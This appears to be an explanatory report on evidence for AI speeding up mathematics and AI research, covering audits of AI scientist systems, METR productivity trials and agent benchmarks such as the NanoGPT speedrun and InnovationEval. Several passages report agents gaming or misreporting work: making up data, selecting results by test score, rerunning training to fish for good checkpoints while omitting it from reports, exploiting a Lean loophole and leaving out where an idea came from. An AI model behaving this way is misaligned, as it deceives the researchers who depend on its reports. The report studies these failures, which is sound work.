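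Luo and colleagues tested for data leakage, in which a model learns from the test data, by deliberately mislabelling 20 or 30 percent of the test examples. A method that hadn't learned from them should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100 percent accuracy. Some of the resulting papers didn't disclose the change of data.

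To test whether the systems misused metrics by reporting only the one that made their results look better, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many colours. The researchers then added errors that lowered one measure more than the other. Neither system consistently reported only the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first, and the AI Scientist used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs.

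The clearest failure was selection after the fact, a form of cherry-picking. Luo and colleagues took five versions of an experiment and ranked them by their scores on the training and validation data, which researchers may legitimately use to choose between methods. They then reversed the test scores, so that the lowest-ranked version had the best test score. After the reversal, The AI Scientist picked that version 49 percent of the time, up from zero, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10 percent of the time, up from 1 percent. Both systems were choosing partly by test score, which inflates the result they report, and the inflation grows with the number of versions they try.

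Luo and colleagues also measured how well a reviewer could detect these failures, but they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to human reviewers. For each failure, the model judged 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Failure | Correct from the paper alone, percent | Correct with logs and code, percent |
|---|---|---|
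| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| All four | 51.4 | 74.0 |

With only the paper, the reviewer did no better than chance. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, partly because the researchers had planted some of the faults in the code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. Among 100 papers, 10 of them faulty, it would catch about 8 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 27 of the sound ones. Since most of the flagged papers would be sound, a journal could use the reviewer to decide which papers to check, but not which to reject.

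### The Erdős problems of October 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, keeps a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the result, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature.

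The search was useful because Bloom hadn't known about those papers. The solutions were correct but not new. Many people concluded from this that AI could look up mathematics but not do it, a view that was badly out of date within a year.

### What AI proved in 2026

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a suitable grid gives somewhat more. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, and that the maximum number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that it was a general-purpose model, not one specialised in mathematics. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. *AI and Human Approaches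 to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) classes this as a result about a growth rate, so it doesn't give the largest number of pairs for any particular n.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. For example, a formula might send (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is

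1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The Jacobian conjecture was that if a formula uses only polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then polynomials can also reverse it. For example, the formula that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and sending (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses it. By July 2026, people using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Adding variables that the formula leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

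Anyone with standard algebra software can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called it extremely quick to verify and wrote that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. By contrast, simple sampling could reach many of AlphaEvolve's records.

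Long proofs take more work to check, but computers can do much of that work. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two cases. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a model had proved this for more than 66 percent of them, up from about 42 percent. The employee who set the model to work had no mathematical training. Mathematicians condensed the argument, and a computer checked it in the proof language Lean. Within weeks another mathematician proved the same bound by a different method.

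In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents found the proof in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The written proof is 166 pages long. *Nature* had earlier reported that AI models could write proofs of at most three or four pages, and quoted Thang Luong of Google DeepMind saying that a hundred pages was "not within their capabilities right now".

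The disappointments of 2024 and 2025 did not predict these results, because a failed test is evidence only about one model, with one set of tools, on one date. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that such limits no longer apply when a better model arrives, whereas a proof that a model has already found still counts. The Erdős episode was therefore good evidence against Weil's claim, but poor evidence about what AI would do next.

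### Why the number of attempts matters

Gusev and Bernal Neira also describe a system that collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and tried to solve them. Automatic grading selected 77 results. Experts reviewed only 15 of them, and one result later turned out to be already known.

To judge how far to trust the 77 results, a reader needs to know how many attempts produced them. Suppose the automatic grader accepts every correct solution and one in a hundred wrong ones. Over 6,500 attempts it would let through about 65 wrong solutions, so only about 12 of the 77 would be correct. If it accepts one wrong solution in a thousand, about 71 would be correct. Had the system tried only 100 problems and selected the same 77, even the worse grader would have let through less than one wrong solution on average. The number of attempts therefore affects the cost of each result and,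 unless the grader is close to perfect, how likely the result is to be correct.

A Google DeepMind team gave a full account of a similar search. Its AI tried the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open and produced 212 candidate solutions. The team graded 200 of them and found that 63 were technically correct, but only 13 addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The AI solved two of the other four completely and two partially. An announcement could accurately have reported 63 correct proofs, 13 meaningful results or two new complete solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because for some of the 13 the AI only found existing papers, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

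*Bolzano* (2026) also reports the number of attempts. The system tried about 1,600 problems from recent papers and flagged 250 answers as promising, and its makers estimate that it solved 90 problems. The true number could be higher, because they didn't systematically check the roughly 1,350 attempts it didn't flag.

### Correct, but new?

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares how quickly researchers in different fields learn that they are wrong. A proof checker responds within seconds, while an attempt to make a new material can take months, and the result then needs interpretation, as the A-Lab dispute showed. Mathematicians can also check answers quickly without a proof checker. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems, and grading their answers took five days.

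Outside mathematics, experts often have to redo the analysis to check an AI system's results. For *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked 102 statements from reports by an AI system that analyses data and reads papers. They judged 79 percent of the statements accurate, but only 58 percent of those that combined evidence to draw a conclusion. Collaborators estimated that one run of the system did six months of their work, but that estimate doesn't subtract the time needed to find the inaccurate statements, about a fifth of the total.

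Questions such as Erdős's, like the Robbins problem, also have the advantage that somebody wrote them down decades ago. But Lean checks only that a proof matches the formal statement, so a person or an agent still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a statement about gases that Lean accepted although it was only trivially true, because the class of objects it referred to contained only zero. They also mention a group of AI agents that passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks by exploiting a loophole in a definition.

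Novelty takes longer to establish, because a search can find an earlier solution but can't prove that none exists. *From Solvers to Research* counts AI results on Erdős problems that needed no significant human help and seemed new at first. For about three in ten, someone later found comparable earlier work, and that share can only rise as people keep looking. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which describes a search through nearly 35,000 papers for open problems, records 140 cases in which the answer already existed. Automatic novelty checks help only if the earlier work is in the collection they search. In one test that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, AI models found fewer than a tenth of the papers that were hardest to locate.

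Importance is a matter of judgement, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues acknowledge in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that only a few experts can judge the novelty and significance of most such results. An "open problem" may be a question that mathematicians have failed to solve for eighty years, or one raised at the end of a recent paper. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. At least 36 of them were first posed in 2026, so few people can have tried them.

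Judging how much humans contributed to a solution requires a record of who did what. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) examined 110 recently solved problems. The published material credits an AI with the key mathematics in 55 cases, mentions AI assistance to human solvers in 36 and mentions no AI in 19. These figures depend on honest disclosure, and credit can be disputed even when the record is detailed. The day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted proofs of similar breakdowns in two related sets of equations. They had worked with AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI for about a year, and had extended a method that two other mathematicians developed. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from the prompts he had entered into its software.

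All of these checks take people's time, and AI has not given people more of it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave agents a topic, a folder of papers and an instruction to keep going. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs in five areas of science and engineering. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that this work would take them months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Until someone reviews the rest, it is unclear how much faster their research has become.

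## How much AI speeds up individual researchers, 2025 to 2026

Most estimates of how much time AI saves come from the people who use it, and hardly anyone checks them against measured times. In the first half of 2025, METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic, tested such estimates in a randomised trial with experienced programmers. It found that AI had slowed them down, although they thought it had sped them up. The programmers weren't AI researchers, but much of AI research is the same kind of work, writing and repairing code.

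### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, which is software whose code anyone can read. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked like this:

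1. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add. The tasks took about two hours on average.
2. The developer estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether the developer was allowed to use AI. If so, the developer could choose any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
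4. The developer did the task, made any changes that a reviewer asked for, and reported the time it had taken.

Because the developers described the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive by splitting the same work into more pieces when they had AI. The result is

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Allowing AI made developers take 19 percent longer across 246 tasks. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, was 2 to 39 percent longer. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but Becker and colleagues corrected for the fact that the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own advance estimates.

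| | Change in time, percent |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20 |
| Forecast by economists | −39 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38 |
| Measured | +19 |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and they were still off by nearly 40 percentage points after months of using it in the study.

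Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, the projects were large and old, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also expected too much of it, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. These conditions favoured working without AI, and the result may not apply to new projects or to code the programmer has never seen.

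The trial also measured only the tools of early 2025. Citing the 19 percent figure as a fact about current AI is the same mistake as concluding from the Erdős episode that AI couldn't do mathematics. The finding about self-reports has held up better, because users of newer models are no better able to tell how long the work would have taken without AI.

### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

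METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presented the results in February 2026, along with reasons not to trust them. With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither figure establishes a speedup.

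METR (2026) thinks the true effect was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part because it meant doing half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

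An invented developer with ten tasks shows what this does to the estimate:

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 | 14.4 | 10 |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 16 | 4 | 75 |
| All ten | 32 | 18.4 | 43 |

If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, even a flawless trial will measure a saving of 10 percent, although AI would save 43 percent on the whole list. The coin flip can't correct this, because the developer chooses what to submit before the coin is flipped.

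Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while an agent was running, and found it hard to say how many hours each task took. METR considered these problems less serious than the missing people and tasks. It also noted that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error, but the missing developers are probably the heaviest users of AI, the people one would most like to know about. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

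The invented developer's 43 percent isn't quite right either. Without AI, the developer might never have spent 16 hours on the last two tasks, in which case AI didn't save those hours.

### Faster work and more valuable work

In May 2026, METR (2026) distinguished three meanings of "uplift". In one of its examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents, which take an hour each, and making software changes, which take five hours each by hand. The engineer averages four documents and 0.8 of a software change a day. AI then cuts the time for a change to one hour but does not speed up the documents. The engineer still splits the day equally, and now produces four documents and four changes.

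- **Uplift on old tasks.** The old day's work would now take 4 + 0.8 = 4.8 hours. The uplift is 8 / 4.8, or 1.7.
- **Uplift on new tasks.** The new day's work would have taken 4 + 20 = 24 hours by hand. The uplift is 24 / 8, or 3.
- **Uplift in value.** This depends on what the work is worth. If its value is the square root of documents times changes, it rises from √3.2 to √16, an uplift of 2.2.

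All three figures are correct for the same engineer using the same AI. The first is too low as a measure of value because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has made quick. The second is too high because the engineer would never have spent twenty hours making four changes by hand. METR's staff call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that somebody does only because AI has made it quick. A person can do such tasks twenty times as fast and produce little more of value.

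*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics behind this ordering, in which value always falls between the other two. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the paper's assumptions about how people value different mixes of work, and that Cunningham and Whitfill replied that the main point holds under broader assumptions. The ordering also holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and plan their time accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial didn't know this, and METR accepts that such misjudgments could reverse the order in practice.

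Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and asked about speed and value separately. The median answer on speed was that AI made people 3 times as fast. Three other questions were about value, such as how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire. The medians for these were between 1.4 and 2. A gap in this direction would be expected if people spent some of their time on Cadillac tasks.

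The levels are harder to trust than the gap. METR worded two of the value questions to get about the same answer, but the answers differed. Only about 2 percent of the people METR cold-emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

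Looking back, the median respondent also thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. METR's first trial was under way then, and AI was slowing its sixteen developers down. The survey covered different people doing different kinds of work, so the two results could both be right, but the contrast gives some reason to doubt the respondents' estimates.

### Code, experiments and agent hours

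AI companies have records that don't depend on anyone's memory. The best-known figure from these records is Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added.

In March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with the company's model Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median estimate was about 4 times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By METR's reasoning, asking only about work people would have done anyway should give a cautious estimate, but METR suspects that people who answer such questions are really thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI.

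One of Anthropic's own examples shows how far the time a person would have needed for a task can exceed the time AI saves. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says this work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the company benefited from fewer errors but did not save four years of anyone's time.

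OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Both figures measure how much AI is used rather than what it accomplishes, and the workday count includes time agents spent on tasks they failed. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once.

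The number of experiments per active experimenter was also higher in August 2026 than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may account for little of the increase. OpenAI also reports, more persuasively, that researchers were asking other teams for less technical help and that one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This suggests agents were removing a real obstacle, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

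In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast when they could use AI, even though the tools slowed them down. A company that measured productivity by counting lines would have reported a large gain.

Extra code can also pile up at later stages of development. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to compare those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that had yet to adopt them. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With agents, the obstacle was code review, where colleagues check a change before it is merged. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck at the company too.

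### What eight times as much code implies

If eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, it may still mean something. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much, in an argument with which some of his colleagues disagree. He starts from a standard formula in economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and the other work doesn't change, output grows by a factor of M^β. Kwa takes β to be one half, so an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

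An obvious objection is that more code may be useless without more ideas and more analysis to go with it. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula, in which a number σ sets how easily code can take the place of other work. At a low σ the two are like left and right shoes, and at a high σ they are like butter and margarine. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the most productive way, and then finds what would produce eight times the code:

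| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding, percent | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95 | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes whether code is of little use by itself or can replace other work. In the first case, researchers would write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. In the second, they would move nearly all their time into coding, so a much smaller speedup would be enough to produce the same increase. The close agreement is partly luck, because the effects cancel almost exactly when the amount of code has grown by a factor of about 7.4 and less well at other values.

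The answer is far more sensitive to β, the share of researchers' time that coding took up before AI. The first formula gives an uplift below 2 if β is less than a third, since the cube root of 8 is 2, and an uplift of 4.3 if β is 70 percent. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite unsure of it.

The other objections are that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job, and that it may speed up unimportant code more than important code. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks with AI allowed led to between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines, with an uncertain central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise. Kwa then adjusts for the second objection and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

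Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and code that redoes all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Fairly modest amounts of both problems would lower the estimate. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of the code left after removing the excess is nearly worthless, then useful code has grown by a factor of 2.7 and the uplift is 1.6.

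Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level within two quarters. His first estimate of 2.8 also leaves out any help that AI gives with work other than coding. If that work has become 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises to 3.2. Overall, he thinks an uplift of about 2.5 is reasonable for researchers at Anthropic, which would raise the company's rate of progress by less.

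The reply addresses wordiness but not barely useful code, which people will probably write more of as coding takes less effort. Kwa assumes that if researchers produced more code, they found it worth writing. That is a strong assumption, because they may simply enjoy working with agents, as Kwa admits, and programmers in the 2025 trial misjudged whether AI was helping them.

### What trials, surveys and counts can measure

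Only a randomised trial can show that AI caused a difference in speed, but its result applies only to the people who agree to take part and the tasks they submit. Good AI makes both participants and tasks harder to get. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR tried to avoid this problem by giving every participant the same task and letting all of them use AI. The task was to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further). METR randomly assigned each person either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

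This small pilot provides a clean comparison of two models, but it can't measure the total uplift from AI because nobody did the task without it. The task also suits AI particularly well because it has a fixed goal and success can be measured with a clock. A working researcher first has to decide whether making that program faster is worth a day's work.

Surveys are cheap, can cover a whole company, and are the only one of these methods in which people are asked directly about value. But they collect opinions, and in the one study that measured both opinion and time for the same people, the opinions were wrong about the direction of the effect. A company could learn more by repeating the same questions every few months if the errors stay about the same size, but nobody has shown that they do. METR suggests asking managers instead of the people doing the work, because managers might be less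 biased.

Counts of code and experiments are good evidence that the way people work has changed, and an eightfold rise is too big to be a measurement artifact. Estimating uplift from these counts requires an assumption about how valuable the extra code is, and Kwa's calculation is useful mainly because it makes that assumption explicit.

By 2026, AI was probably making individual researchers more productive, by a factor of about 1.4 to 3 according to the more careful estimates. None of those estimates comes from a trial that compared work with and without AI.

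## AI agents tested on AI research, 2025 to 2026

If AI agents could do AI research alone, a company could add researchers by buying more computing power. Several groups have therefore given agents research problems and compared their results with people's. For this comparison, the groups needed problems that people had already worked hard on, with a good record of their progress.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

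One such record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants all use eight NVIDIA H100 graphics processors and must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that the model hasn't trained on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimiser and nearly everything else. They publish the code behind each record, and the next contestant starts from it.

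By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. In April, METR used an AI model to help judge where each idea in the records had come from. Techniques that contestants copied or adapted from elsewhere had made training about 20 times as fast, and ideas invented in the contest, including the optimiser Muon, had made it a further 1.6 times as fast.

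Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The list of records in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) gives the size of each improvement:

| Agent | What it changed | Cut in training time, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Communication between processors, and shortcuts between layers | 1.2 |
| Locus | The kernel that computes the loss | 0.9 |
| Aster | How a kernel reads memory | 0.5 |
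| Station | The lowest learning rate, and the length of the training texts | 1.3 |

Together, these four records cut the training time by about 4 percent, while all 41 records from Hiverge's to Station's cut it by 44 percent. METR judged the agents' ideas fairly shallow, but so were many human ideas from the same period, and four records are too few to show a difference. Station also found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

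It's hard to tell from these records how good the agents were. A person shared the credit each time, and the records don't show how much that person guided the agent, how many attempts failed or how much computing they took. Some of the improvements may also work only on small models, as happened with many of the optimisers the Stanford group tested.

Contamination is a bigger problem, because the code for every old record is on the internet. When METR later started agents from a record set in November 2024, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one made after that record. Starting from the newest record largely avoids this problem, since nobody has yet published the next improvement. The agent may still have learned useful ideas from research papers, but human contestants read those too.

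### What a 1 percent improvement costs

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare agents with people on equal budgets. It calculated each agent's expenditure horizon, the amount of money that would buy the same improvement from the agent as from people. With a smaller budget the agent achieves more, and with a larger one people do. The calculation had four steps:

1. METR estimated the cost of human progress. Two prolific contestants said that six of their records, worth 9.8 percent in total, had taken them about 140 hours. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at roughly 16 hours per 1 percent. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.
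2. It ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each could spend about $10,000 on model fees and graphics processors over five days.
3. It reran the solutions that the agents reported as improvements at least 40 times each, to remove the effect of luck.
4. It plotted each agent's confirmed improvement against its spending and found where the curve crossed the line for people.

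If g(E) is the agent's improvement in percent after spending E dollars, the horizon is the value of E at which

g(E) = E / 2,500

An invented agent that finds most of its improvements early shows how this works:

| Money spent | Agent's improvement, percent | People's improvement, percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $3,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| $10,000 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

This agent does no better than people at its $3,000 horizon, so using it doesn't save $3,000. A sensible manager would stop it at $500, when it has done work that would have cost $2,000 in human labour, and let people continue. That saves $1,500. Running the agent again would add little if it can find only the easy improvements and has already found them, which METR compares to picking the apples within reach.

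In the real test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up in the reruns, so their horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 percent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 percent faster. Gains of that size equal one or two typical human records. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth 50 to 60 percent of those gains, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected one change that stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, but he liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

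These runs were preliminary, with only one reported per model, and the horizons depend heavily on what human progress costs. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 percent, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400, and at $1,000 it would be $120. METR's figure of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out the published research that contestants drew on and the roughly 500 hours that one of them spent thinking and talking about the contest. The agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers work with agents.

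Newer models have done much better on a related contest scored by training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8 percent of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39 percent, and Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82 percent. METR's July figures are therefore a poor guide to later models.

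Fable 5's lead is smaller than it looks, though. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power, ranks each model by its best run, and Fable 5's lasted almost nine days, while GPT-5.5's lasted about one. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41 percent of the gap and the next best model, Opus 5, had closed 36 percent. None of the 18 models passed the human record, and catching up with a public record is easier than breaking one, because some of the methods behind it may have been in a model's training data.

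### Rediscovering a published method

An agent can do well at the speedrun by making many small adjustments. Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether agents could come up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

Epoch AI chose a technique from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent received a strong older method, 3,000 GPU-hours of computing and an instruction to invent something better. Its score was the share of SDPO's gain that it achieved:

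score = (agent's result − older method's result) / (SDPO's result − older method's result)

If the older method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent that reached 53.5 would get 35 percent.

To prevent contamination, Epoch AI used two models that weren't trained on the SDPO paper, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut off their internet access. The researchers then read the agents' reasoning to find out where the ideas came from, because an agent could also get a high score with an old idea.

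On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35 percent. But its method made training much slower, and the score fell to 15 percent when Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times and excluded gains from breaking the rules. The method also seems to have come from earlier work that the agent had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both agents wrote reports that suggested otherwise. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. In its notes, Fable 5 described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. The AI Scientist had similarly picked results after the fact, but here the transcripts show that both agents had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.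 A company that used such agents would have to pay people to check everything the agents reported.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI had finished. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results couldn't show whether they would have invented the method, but they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the published result even when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

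Owen and Bye conclude that AI can't yet automate AI research, though they describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Their results support that conclusion, because an agent that could replace researchers entirely should be able to do this task. The results are weaker evidence of how far the agents are from an ordinary researcher. SDPO is a single method that was chosen because it had worked, and many human projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to produce anything as good.

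Another way to avoid contamination is to use unpublished research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. An accompanying post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When reviewers criticised their findings, the agents added caveats and carried on.

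### Choosing experiments

Agents have done better when someone else chose the problem and supplied a clear score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. The model under test described each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back.

Twenty-four human experts worked through the same coding agent, without AI help in planning. At least two of them tried each of the eight tasks, and the better attempt became the baseline. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The result is a ratio:

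compute multiplier = hours the expert needed for a score / hours the model needed for the same score

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is strong evidence that it chose experiments efficiently on these tasks, since the computing budgets were equal and the baseline was the best of several well-paid specialists. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

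The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 3 months from December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores, however, doubled about every 15 months throughout. Both trends can be real, because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 95 points in 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to reach 100. A model that reaches 100 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, has a compute multiplier of 2, but it may finish with 103, only 3 points above the expert.

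Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model check 540 of the models' final submissions for original ideas, and it found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts didn't produce new components either. They mostly combined existing methods, as the better models did, so this result doesn't show that people are more inventive on tasks of this kind.

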